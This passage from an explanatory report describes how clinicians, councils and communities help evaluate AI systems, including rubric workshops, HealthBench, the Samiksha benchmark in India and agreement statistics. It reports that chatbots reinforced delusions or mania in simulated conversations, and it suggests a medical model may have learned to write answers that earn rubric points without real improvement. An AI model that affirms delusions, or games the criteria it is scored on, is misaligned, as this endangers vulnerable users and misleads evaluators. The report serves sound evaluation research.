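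In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published a far larger test of 77 model variants from several companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Recent models still had trouble with less obvious cases, such as a request for a story about suicide that seems to be about the user. The test relied on simulated users and model judges, although Transluce checked both against human labels and anonymised data on real use. The results support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT became safer, but older models from other companies had the same fault, so the work of OpenAI's clinicians can't explain all of the general improvement.

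### When the experts disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each clinician approved half of the answers, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and correcting for this gives an agreement score of 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each approved 80% of the answers, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the corrected score would be only 0.09 to 0.28. A company that reports agreement should therefore also report how often its raters approved answers.

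*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined why experts disagree in this way. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists scored 360 answers by four language models to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They rated each answer on eight criteria, using a five-point scale. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria, below the usual minimum of 0.40. A reliability of 1 would mean that all variation in the scores came from real differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on suicide, where scores were on average 0.60 points from their mean, than on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where the average was 0.46 points.

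The experts disagreed most about whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits. One psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer recommended professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. Another gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 on this criterion, and the second gave 163 of the same answers a 2, so the average of 3 represents neither opinion.

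The two psychiatrists disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do. Adding more psychiatrists wouldn't solve this, since the average would then depend on how many holding each view the company happened to recruit. A company can instead openly decide whether the reminder is compulsory, record who objected, and then ask raters the simpler question of whether the reminder is there. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve experts' disagreements instead of averaging them.

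The study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how widespread such differences are. They also judged single answers without knowing the patient, which is harder than their usual work. Other clinicians have agreed much more closely when their rubric listed specific safe and unsafe behaviours. But the study shows that shared training and a practice session don't guarantee a shared standard, so organisers should measure agreement on a small batch before paying for thousands of ratings.

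Clinicians can also contribute without scoring anything. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how members of the network advised on safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. They helped decide when the system should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation was relevant and how long the model should take it into account. In the company's internal tests across several conversations, safe answers increased by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in those involving harm to others. The tests covered the whole change, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' advice rather than the engineering.

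### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI also has a small standing panel that resembles Google's roundtable more closely. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the panel's members, who are researchers in psychology, psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction. Press reports at the time counted eight members, but by June 2026 the company's page listed six. The panel meets regularly with OpenAI's teams to discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations and what healthy use looks like.

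Their clearest influence came before the council was formed. While OpenAI was developing parental controls, it asked individual experts which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their answers affected the tone of the messages that parents receive. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later feature that the council contributed to. Adults can name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if its systems and human reviewers detect signs that the user is at serious risk of self-harm. The announcement includes praise from a council member, but OpenAI doesn't explain what the council asked it to change.

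ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) relays a criticism by the technology site Ars Technica that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, even though a court case had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. OpenAI could consult such specialists through its large physician network, but there they would answer the questions the company sends them, whereas on the council they could discuss whether the company is asking the right questions.

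In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "adult mode", a planned feature that would have let ChatGPT write erotica. The council's members objected unanimously when the company briefed them in January 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

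The council's unanimous objection in January did not stop the project. OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March, and reports differ in how much they credit the council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists advisers among those whose opposition led to the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* attributes it more directly to concerns among employees and investors. The council was right about the age check, which The Decoder also mentions as a technical obstacle. The check had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and with 100 million underage users a week, it could have let about 12 million of them through.

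### Choices for the organiser

A standing panel suits a company whose questions recur or whose products take time to understand. But the company picks the members before it knows all the questions, so the panel can lack expertise it turns out to need, as with the missing suicide specialist. A small permanent core can set priorities and follow up on earlier advice, and specialists can join for particular subjects. For a single well-defined task, such as grading a batch of answers, recruiting experts just for that task is simpler and makes it easier to match them to the work.

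Long relationships can also make members less critical. Smith-Loud and colleagues count the outside experts' growing trust in Google as a benefit, one the experts might pass on to their communities. That is good for Google's reputation, but an evaluator needs members who will still say that a product is bad. Fixed terms help, especially if some members leave each year and the company can't dismiss anyone for an unwelcome opinion.

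Professionals can connect a single complaint to a wider body of evidence, and product teams may find their advice easier to use. But they can't replace people with direct experience, such as parents who have received a message about a teenager in distress. Organisers can combine both kinds of expertise by giving them different tasks. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, had a stakeholder panel that combined clinical and lived experience. Its members helped develop the benchmark and rubric and interpret the findings, and clinicians rated the transcripts. The chair of a mixed panel has to make sure the professionals don't do all the talking. It may help to hold a separate meeting for lay members first, so they arrive with an agreed list of concerns.

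A company must also decide how much power to give the panel. Google's roundtable and OpenAI's council can only advise, and OpenAI states that it remains responsible for its own decisions. This arrangement is defensible because the company is legally liable for its products, and a handful of experts it selected have no mandate from the public. A binding vote would also need precise rules about which decisions it covers, or the company could avoid it by calling a launch an experiment.

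Purely advisory panels, however, are easy to ignore. Without giving a panel a veto, a company can strengthen it by promising to answer each recommendation in writing before launch, giving reasons for any refusal and naming the manager who decided. If the members object unanimously, the company can agree to delay the launch until senior management has heard them in person. It can also allow the panel to publish its advice after an agreed period, which makes the advice harder to ignore.

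A group formed in September 2026 is more independent. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) describes nine mathematicians who advise OpenAI, and any other AI company that asks, on how to release mathematical results responsibly. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group. Its members take no pay and plan to publish their recommendations. They don't evaluate products, but a company could set up an evaluation panel in the same way, with an outside host that chooses the members and controls publication. If the members need to be paid, the company could give the host a fixed sum in advance, and the host could pay them regardless of what they conclude.

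## Letting communities define what is measured

The psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI were all applying the same rubric. Evaluators can avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing on what they mean before scoring begins. People without technical training can contribute most at this stage.

### From a vague idea to a score

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI face the same problem and should borrow the same methods. They adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that divides measurement into three steps.

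Systematisation turns a vague idea into a precise definition. Suppose a company wants to know how much demeaning text its chatbot produces. "Demeaning text" could cover any social group and many kinds of insult. The evaluators might limit it to text about women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They would then list the forms it takes, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They would also decide how to combine their observations, for instance by adding up the occurrences.

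Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument. The evaluators decide who will do the counting, perhaps linguists, members of the groups concerned or paid crowdworkers. They write instructions with examples and counterexamples, and test them on a small scale to find ambiguities. Application means using the instrument on a sample of the chatbot's outputs, and the results hold only for the kind of output sampled. The evaluators may have to go back a step at any point, for example to revise the definition if a colleague notices that the list of insults leaves out common slurs.

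A disabled person can argue that pity belongs on the list of demeaning forms without knowing anything about software. Evaluators who never write a definition still make the same choices, but they make them in scoring code or annotation instructions. Wallach and colleagues point out that people outside the field find it hard to dispute choices made there. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a structured form for recording a definition and a worksheet for checking it, which would give outsiders a document to correct.

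### From comments to criteria

Johnson and colleagues tested how this could work in practice. They wanted to measure whether AI-generated pictures of objects were "culturally appropriate", and left it to three communities to decide what that meant. Researchers who belonged to each community chose two objects:

- For blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, a guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille by touch.
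- For residents of Kerala, the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a snake boat used in festival races.
- For residents of Tamil Nadu, Pallanguzhi, a board game with rows of pits, and the Mridangam, a drum with two heads.

Ten people in the United Kingdom took part, along with nine from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The online workshops were meant to take about an hour, but the British ones lasted 45 to 90 minutes and the Indian ones lasted two hours. British participants received £75 and Indian participants received a voucher for 500 rupees, or roughly £5, a gap that other organisers should be ready to justify.

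Each blind participant came with a partner of their choice, usually a sighted friend or relative. The facilitator read out a description of each picture, following a template created by a blind member of the team so that the descriptions covered every cane's shape, material and colour. The facilitator then asked the pair to imagine a media company choosing pictures for people's slides, and to say whether it could show this picture or should never show it, and why. After ten pictures of an object, the pair listed the features that mattered most and discussed which could vary.

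In India, four or five people discussed 16 pictures of one object. They rated each picture individually before discussing it, so that everyone could form an opinion before hearing the others. When the researchers prompted one of the image generators with "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", it produced food and buildings, so they used long English descriptions of the objects instead. This let participants spend their time on less obvious errors.

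Afterwards, the researchers sorted the comments into visible features and the reasons people gave for them. For example, blind participants objected to canes that looked like walking sticks, because walking sticks have a different purpose and mostly sighted people use them. The researchers turned the feature into a criterion, "no wooden walking sticks", and the reason into a heading for similar criteria. They left out features that participants considered less important or disagreed about. The six rubrics contain 48 yes-or-no criteria in all, and a picture is appropriate only if it meets every criterion for its object.

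The table applies the guide cane rubric, in paraphrase, to an imagined picture of a man with a cane.

| Criterion | What the picture shows | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The cane is not deformed | The shaft is straight and in one piece | Yes |
| The handle is not curved | The handle is hooked like an umbrella's | No |
| The cane is a long stick of about five feet | It reaches the man's shoulder | Yes |
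| Part of the shaft is white | The shaft is white and red | Yes |
| There is a tip at the bottom | There is a rubber tip | Yes |
| It is not a wooden walking stick | It looks like painted metal | Yes |
| It has no decorative stripes like a candy cane | Red stripes spiral down the shaft | No |

The picture meets five of the seven criteria, so it fails. If each criterion were worth one point, it would score 71%. The strict rule makes sense for a picture meant to show the public what a guide cane is, because a single wrong feature can turn it into a different object. But a picture with one fault gets the same result as a picture with seven, so a product team could fix several faults without seeing any improvement in the results. The team should also look at how often pictures fail each criterion.

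Used this way, the rubrics showed clear differences between image generators. Johnson and colleagues scored 50 new pictures of each object from five models that are now old. GPT Image-1 drew an appropriate guide cane nine times out of ten, while Flux.1 Dev never produced an appropriate picture of any object, and no model produced an appropriate snake boat. GPT Image-1's faulty drums mostly had decorative patterns that don't belong, whereas the other models left out the black circular membrane in the middle of the drumhead.

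### Could a language model have written the rubrics?

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's, except that it allowed silk as well as cotton. Its rubric for the Mridangam left out the black membrane, which gives the drum its tone. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person and forbidden by the community's rubric. Its rubric for the guide cane included a red band, although workshop participants had explained that red tape often means the user is both deaf and blind.

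One of the researchers made this comparison with community members on the team, using a single rubric per object from a model that is now old. A newer model might describe a braille notetaker accurately, but blind people would still need to decide how they want the device to appear. Notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and participants consistently preferred pictures of the braille keyboard, partly because this supports their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

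Johnson and colleagues suggest showing a few community members a model-written rubric as a quick first check. The rubric may be good enough to start with if they find little to correct, but serious errors mean the object needs a proper workshop. This would save time with the saree, though people who start from a finished list may be less likely to raise something new.

### How well a model judge applied them

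GPT-4o also served as the model judge. For each object, the researcher who had run the workshops scored the 50 new pictures by hand, and the team compared those scores with GPT-4o's. The last column of the table shows the agreement a judge would have reached by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Approved by the researcher | Approved by the judge | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
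|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The judge and the researcher agreed on 78% to 88% of the pictures, but the judge did better than rejecting every picture only for the guide cane. Most of the pictures were bad, so agreement that isn't corrected for chance is not very informative here. For the braille notetaker, the judge approved about ten of the 50 pictures, and the researcher had rejected roughly three-quarters of those ten, so a company that used the judge to select pictures for publication would have published mostly wrong ones.

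The judge's accuracy varied greatly between criteria. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells. The researcher found valid braille in 10% of the pictures, and the judge found it in 66%. Agreement was above 80% for 44% of the criteria. For four of these, including whether the pits of a Pallanguzhi board are round and evenly spaced, the judge missed every violation, and agreement was high only because violations were uncommon.

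People had trouble with the rubrics too. When a second researcher who hadn't attended the workshops scored the same pictures, the two agreed on 88% to 100% of pictures for five of the objects, but on only 64% for the guide cane, which was lower than the model judge's rate. The second researcher took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two white sections, when one was enough. The ban on "heavy embellishments" on the saree caused more trouble. The workshop facilitator remembered that participants had accepted a patterned border and objected only to decoration on the rest of the cloth, but none of this was in the rubric. Example pictures of what was and wasn't acceptable would have helped both the second researcher and the model judge.

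### A rubric written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies the same idea to medical advice on a much larger scale. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. The benchmark has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Each conversation has its own rubric, whereas a guide cane rubric works for any picture of a guide cane, because good advice on chest pain has little in common with good advice on a rash.

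According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). The evaluator then averages the scores over all conversations and counts a negative average as zero.

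Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler. An invented rubric might award 10 points for asking the child's weight, 6 for listing signs that need urgent care and 4 for using plain language, and deduct 8 for suggesting aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children. An answer that does all four scores (10 + 6 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 60%. A short answer that only asks the child's weight scores 50%. The dangerous answer scores higher because its good points outweigh the penalty. The guide cane rule, under which a single fault means failure, wouldn't help because it would fail both answers. A company should therefore report dangerous errors separately.

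The scoring also favors longer answers, which tend to meet more criteria. Developers can also train a model to do well on rubrics. KMed-31B, a medical model, was trained partly by rewarding answers that met criteria written by another AI model. It scored 51% on the hardest part of HealthBench, compared with 24% for the model it was built on, and beat much larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its scores on medical exams and published clinical cases hardly changed. The improvement may be real, since talking to patients takes different skills from passing exams, but the model may also have learned to write the kind of answer that earns points.

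When OpenAI checked its model judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians, the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of open medical models, tested two other model judges on the related task of finding faulty items among 60 pieces of AI-generated training data. One judge caught nine of the ten items that a clinician had rejected, but also rejected 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. The other caught eight of the ten and rejected 11 of the 50. Results depend on which model does the judging, so a company shouldn't compare scores obtained with different judges.

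HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of HealthBench, limits the disagreement between physicians by keeping only 34 important criteria that several physicians had validated (*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models*, 2026). For the successor, HealthBench Professional, at least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics in three phases (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). It contains 525 conversations between physicians and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, chosen from 15,079 candidates partly because they were difficult for OpenAI's models. In about a third of the 525 conversations, the physician was deliberately trying to make the model fail.

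The best system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than physicians in the relevant specialty who had web access and unlimited time. This is a strong result, though the evaluation measures written answers and not patient outcomes.

HealthBench Professional has begun to replace HealthBench. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, kept HealthBench Professional but left out HealthBench because it no longer separated current models well enough. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was using both. By then, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and OpenAI turned their feedback into further criteria.

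Physicians wrote the criteria on clarity as well as the medical ones. They are the right people to decide whether a dose is safe, but they may not be the best judges of whether an explanation is clear to a frightened parent. A company could keep the medical criteria and ask patients to draft the ones on clarity and tone, in workshops like those for the guide cane.

### Scoring business plans together

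Some groups can evaluate an AI system without producing a benchmark. For *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in Maryland with 14 entrepreneurs who had little access to professional advice. Each entrepreneur used BizChat, an AI tool that writes business plans. A lender may refuse a loan if the plan contains a wrong price or an invented product.

The tool showed each part of the plan next to what the entrepreneur had originally told it, so a neighbour could also see whether the two matched. Participants discussed their plans with one another and used paper rubrics to compare them. The group could help with questions an owner finds hard to answer alone. Only the owner knows whether a price is right, but someone who has applied for a loan may know better what a lender expects. In follow-up interviews, two participants said they had taken printed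 copies home. One participant showed hers to two people. One of them called it "official", and the other wanted to add more.

Zhao and colleagues present this as early work and didn't test whether groups found more errors than people working alone. They also don't say who wrote the rubrics, so the workshops are better evidence that people will score AI outputs together than that they will define the criteria themselves.

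### When members disagree

In a third of cases, participants in the picture study disagreed about whether a picture was appropriate. Disagreement ranged from 13% for the snake boat to 63% for the Pallanguzhi board. Johnson and colleagues dropped contested features from the rubrics, and acknowledge that this can favour the dominant view within a community.

Before deleting a contested criterion, organisers should ask whether people are thinking of different cases. For example, participants couldn't agree whether a guide cane with red tape was appropriate, so the rubric doesn't mention the tape. But if red tape often shows that the user is deaf as well as blind, it is right for some canes and wrong for others. The rubric could require it when someone asks for a picture of a deafblind person and leave it out otherwise.

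Other disputes are about taste or politics, and rewording the rubric won't settle them. A company can score the pictures under each version of the rubric and report both results. If the same model scores best under both, the dispute doesn't affect the choice of model. If not, someone has to decide whose preference counts, and the company should say who made that decision.

A rubric can also omit a preference that everyone shares. The participants clearly preferred braille keyboards, but the final rubric for the notetaker accepts either kind, because a list of minimum requirements has no place for a preference between acceptable options. An optional criterion worth extra points would preserve it.

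### When a few people stand for many

Four people discussed the Kasavu saree, and another four discussed the snake boat. Even if the researchers had picked participants at random, a view held by one Keralan in five would have had a 41% chance of being absent from a group of four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). The team instead recruited through its own social networks and held the workshops in English, which excluded people who speak only Malayalam, the language of Kerala.

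Four people may be enough to establish that a snake boat has a pointed stern, which most people who know the boat could confirm, but they are too few to show how Keralans want the world to see their festivals. For questions about how a community wants to be seen, organisers should take the draft rubric to new people from other parts of the community and ask what they would remove or add.

The rubrics' verdicts matched the majority view among participants for more than 80% of the workshop pictures, but the criteria came from comments on those same pictures. A fairer test would use new pictures, rated by people who hadn't helped to write the rubric. Evaluators should also recheck a rubric before using it elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues warn that blind people in Tanzania might want different criteria for a guide cane.

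### What a judge cannot see

Some criteria cover features that a picture can't show or that lie outside the frame. The body of a Mridangam must be jackwood and its heads animal skin, but neither a person nor a model can be sure of this from a photograph. Johnson and colleagues counted a criterion as met if the picture showed too little detail to decide. This avoids lowering a good picture's score because of its cropping, but it also favors pictures that show less. Six of the ten criteria for the snake boat concern its crew, so an empty boat meets all six. Adding a third answer, "can't tell", would stop missing evidence from counting as success.

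Organisers can sometimes replace a hidden property with a visible sign of it, such as the colour and grain of the wood, if community members agree that the sign is good enough. Dropping a criterion merely because the model judge applies it badly is riskier, because many of the criteria that GPT-4o handled worst were among those that participants cared about most. For example, blind people can't read the dots on a notetaker unless they form valid braille cells. A newer judge may do better, but the company has to test it on each criterion and count missed violations separately from overall agreement. It can then use the judge to check the colour of canes and pay people who read braille to check the dots.

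## Benchmarks built with local organisations

In the picture workshops, researchers chose guide canes as the subject of the test, and participants then decided what a guide cane should look like. A benchmark built with a community also gives local people a say in the questions. Samiksha, a benchmark built this way in India, began in the summer of 2025 as a test of chatbots' health advice in three languages and later expanded to law, finance and education.

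### How the Samiksha pilot worked

Three organisations ran the pilot. Karya, which offers paid digital work to Indians on low incomes, recruited and trained the data workers. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI, planned how communities would take part, and Microsoft Research India advised on methods.

The researchers first consulted five civil-society organisations working in health, four of which already had a chatbot in use. They had hoped to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but the organisations had time only for a few hour-long conversations, so the interviews became open discussions of what people ask and what makes an answer useful. The organisations were not paid.

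The researchers grouped the topics from these interviews into eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, and added a ninth for everything else. Fifteen data workers, five for each language, then wrote about 50 questions each, 810 in total. They could skip any topic they found too sensitive. Coordinators gave feedback to keep the questions from being vague or reading like an exam paper. One worker had heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if this was true. Another asked what to do when the older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

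Sample questions helped the workers get started but also influenced what they wrote. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. The workers also tended to write less urgent questions than people ask in a real emergency. The team had translated 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs, but left them out of the evaluation because many, such as one about how to take "the shadow pill", made sense only as part of the original conversation. Hamna and colleagues now suggest using such questions as starting points that data workers can expand with local detail.

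Three models answered the 810 questions: Sarvam-M from India, Qwen3-235B from China and Llama 3.1 405B from the United States. The team didn't write reference answers, partly because this would have taken a lot of experts' time and partly because many questions have no single right answer. Instead, 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged each answer's clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion and explained their choice in a voice note. They also picked the answer they preferred from pairs of answers.

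The civil-society organisations' advice shaped these criteria, but the test did not reflect all of it. They had said that a good chatbot should first ask for missing details, since people often leave them out. The test consisted of one question and one answer, so a model that asked for more information could not receive a reply. The organisations also disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic answer, while another wanted complete facts with references. The broad criteria left each rater to decide which was better.

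### People and model judges

People gave Qwen3 the highest average score, with Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. Two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself, ranked the models in broadly the same order but gave almost every answer close to full marks. On individual answers, each judge's scores correlated only weakly with people's (about 0.13), while the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other. Agreement was weakest on helpfulness, where Sarvam-M's correlation with people was 0.02. People took marks off for missing information, subtle factual errors and awkward language that the judges tended to overlook.

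When comparing pairs of answers, people preferred Qwen3's, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's. Sarvam-M, as a judge, also preferred Qwen3's, so a bias towards its own answers can't explain the results.

Hamna and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace people here. This is sensible for these two judges, but the low correlations have more than one possible cause. A judge that gives nearly everything full marks leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Disagreement between people would also lower the correlation, even with an excellent judge. An evaluator therefore needs to know how well two people agree before attributing the low correlations to the judge.

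### Cohen's kappa

The usual chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each accepted answers at random at their own actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

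Suppose two raters each accept 80 of 100 answers and agree on 80 of them.

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First rater rejects | 10 | 10 |

By chance, both would accept 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement. The bottom row shows why, since the second rater rejected only half of the 20 answers that the first rejected. A company trying to catch bad health advice should care more about these 20 than about the 70 that both raters accepted.

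Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all answers are good. If two raters each accept 95% of answers and agree on 92%, kappa is only about 0.16, because chance alone predicts 90.5% agreement. It helps to publish the full table of ratings as well as the kappa. On a scale like Samiksha's, the basic formula treats "yes" versus "somewhat" as the same level of disagreement as "yes" versus "no", so evaluators often use a weighted version that counts near misses as partial agreement. For more than two raters, a common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale.

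### From 810 questions to 23,785

*Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) describes the expansion, which has 23,785 questions in 11 languages, about 540 for each combination of language and subject. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* records the launch of the results that December. The team consulted 14 civil-society organisations, again without paying them. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of 14 models, and four model judges assessed the same 14 and three others.

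The pilot's data workers had struggled to judge accuracy, even as a general impression, so the new form asks whether they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it. For content and language, they tick specific faults, such as "too long" or "spelling or grammar mistakes". Each of these two parts scores 3 with no faults, 2 with one and 1 with two or more. Raters also judge how well the answer reflects their local context, and the overall score is the average of the four parts. For example, an answer would score (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25 if it had no language faults and one content fault, the rater would trust it after checking, and it partly reflected the local context.

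Raters who can't judge the local context may say so, which the scheme records as −1. Including these cases in the average would lower a perfect answer to an unfamiliar question from 3 to 2, so anyone copying the scheme should leave them out. People may also trust a confident answer that is wrong, so trust isn't a substitute for accuracy.

GPT-5's position depended heavily on who judged it and how.

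| Method | Top model | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
| People score single answers | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 14th of 14 |
| People choose between two answers | Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | 2nd of 14 |
| Model judges score single answers | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |
| Model judges choose between two answers | GPT-5 | 1st of 14 |

Bhat and colleagues call the gap between people and model judges the "GPT-5 paradox". They found that GPT-5's answers were often long and full of jargon, with little advice that an Indian user could act on. But GPT-5 came second when people chose between two answers, so the paradox comes partly from asking people in two different ways. People filling in a form that lists faults may mark a long answer down for its length and wording, but still prefer it in a direct choice because it contains more. The scores for single answers were also close, with GPT-5 only 0.25 points behind the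 top model. All these models now have successors, so the lesson about method will stay useful for longer than the ranking.

The team also showed two of the judges examples of human ratings before they began scoring. With these examples, Sarvam-M's rankings moved closer to the human rankings, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth in Sarvam-M's list. The examples came only from cases where two people had fully agreed, so they gave the judges little guidance on difficult cases.

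Two people scored each of 30,510 answers, and the two sets of scores produced the same top three models. This gives some support to the ranking, but it doesn't show that the two people usually agreed about a particular answer, because individual differences can cancel out over thousands of ratings. A company that wants to block dangerous answers one at a time needs agreement on individual answers, which kappa would measure.

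The expansion brought experts back at the end, when 11 experts from six civil-society organisations reviewed a small set of answers in online workshops on health, education and finance. The health experts said that in urgent cases a chatbot shouldn't suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because people who are afraid of a diagnosis may take the easier option. A data worker might well have praised the same answer as complete. An expert from Nagaland, in the north-east, pointed out that models recommended courses in digital technology, while many young people there want to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. The workshops mostly used English answers, which limited what the experts could say about language.

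### Earlier and later projects in India

Samiksha grew out of work on comparing models in Indian languages. In *Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), Karya's workers made 90,000 evaluations of 30 models in 10 languages, and model judges made another 30,000. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B did best in most of the languages. The *Pariksha Tech Report* (2024) describes the workers as coming from every Indian state, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities, and presents this as the first time such a community had evaluated language models. The workers compared models' answers, much as visitors do on public voting sites. Samiksha added the consultation with civil-society organisations, and its workers were also asked to write the questions.

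Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced in February 2026 that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on evaluations in subjects such as agriculture and law. Experts from Indian non-profits, including Digital Green and Adalat AI, are helping build them. Anthropic said the work would inform future models and that it intended to make the evaluations public. Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* describes the evaluation as still under way.

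A developer that commissions a benchmark can use it on models it hasn't released, which outside researchers usually can't do. But the organisations that help build the benchmark may also depend on the developer. For example, Anthropic supports Adalat AI's WhatsApp helpline, which uses Claude to update people on their court cases. Adalat AI's staff therefore know what litigants ask, but they also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company whose model they are helping to test. Karya could reduce this risk by including legal experts with no other connection to Anthropic.

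The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of the kind of error that legal experts can catch. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe, but she doesn't want him to go to jail. A chatbot replies in English, citing a section of the domestic violence law. The answer would probably pass a test of legal knowledge, but it ignores her dilemma. An answer based on advice from legal organisations explains, in her mix of languages, that she can ask a court for a protection order, which is different from sending her husband to jail.

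### Letting users define success

All these projects collect questions first and judge the answers afterwards. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) instead studies tasks that people were already doing. Its browser extension lets ChatGPT users submit a conversation, along with what they wanted from it, how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Users can delete their reports later. Other communities can run their own copy of the software and change the questions on the form.

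In a two-week pilot, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. Average satisfaction was high, at 4.19, but 23% of the conversations failed, counting only those where the student's comments or rating indicated that the conversation hadn't achieved its goal. One student rated a conversation with 16 follow-up messages 4 out of 5 but noted that about 10% of it was inaccurate, which neither the rating nor the transcript would have revealed.

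Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single question. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement could therefore be counting failures as successes. The cause is unclear, because bad answers lead people to try again, but difficult tasks also take longer and fail more often. In coding, where conversations were long, 32% failed.

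The students chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower. The students defined success for each task, but the researchers designed the form and sorted the failures into categories. A community that wanted more control could design the form and choose the categories itself.

### The assumptions inside a benchmark

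A benchmark can look international and still test a narrow kind of knowledge. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and 600 conversations sampled from the public voting site Chatbot Arena.

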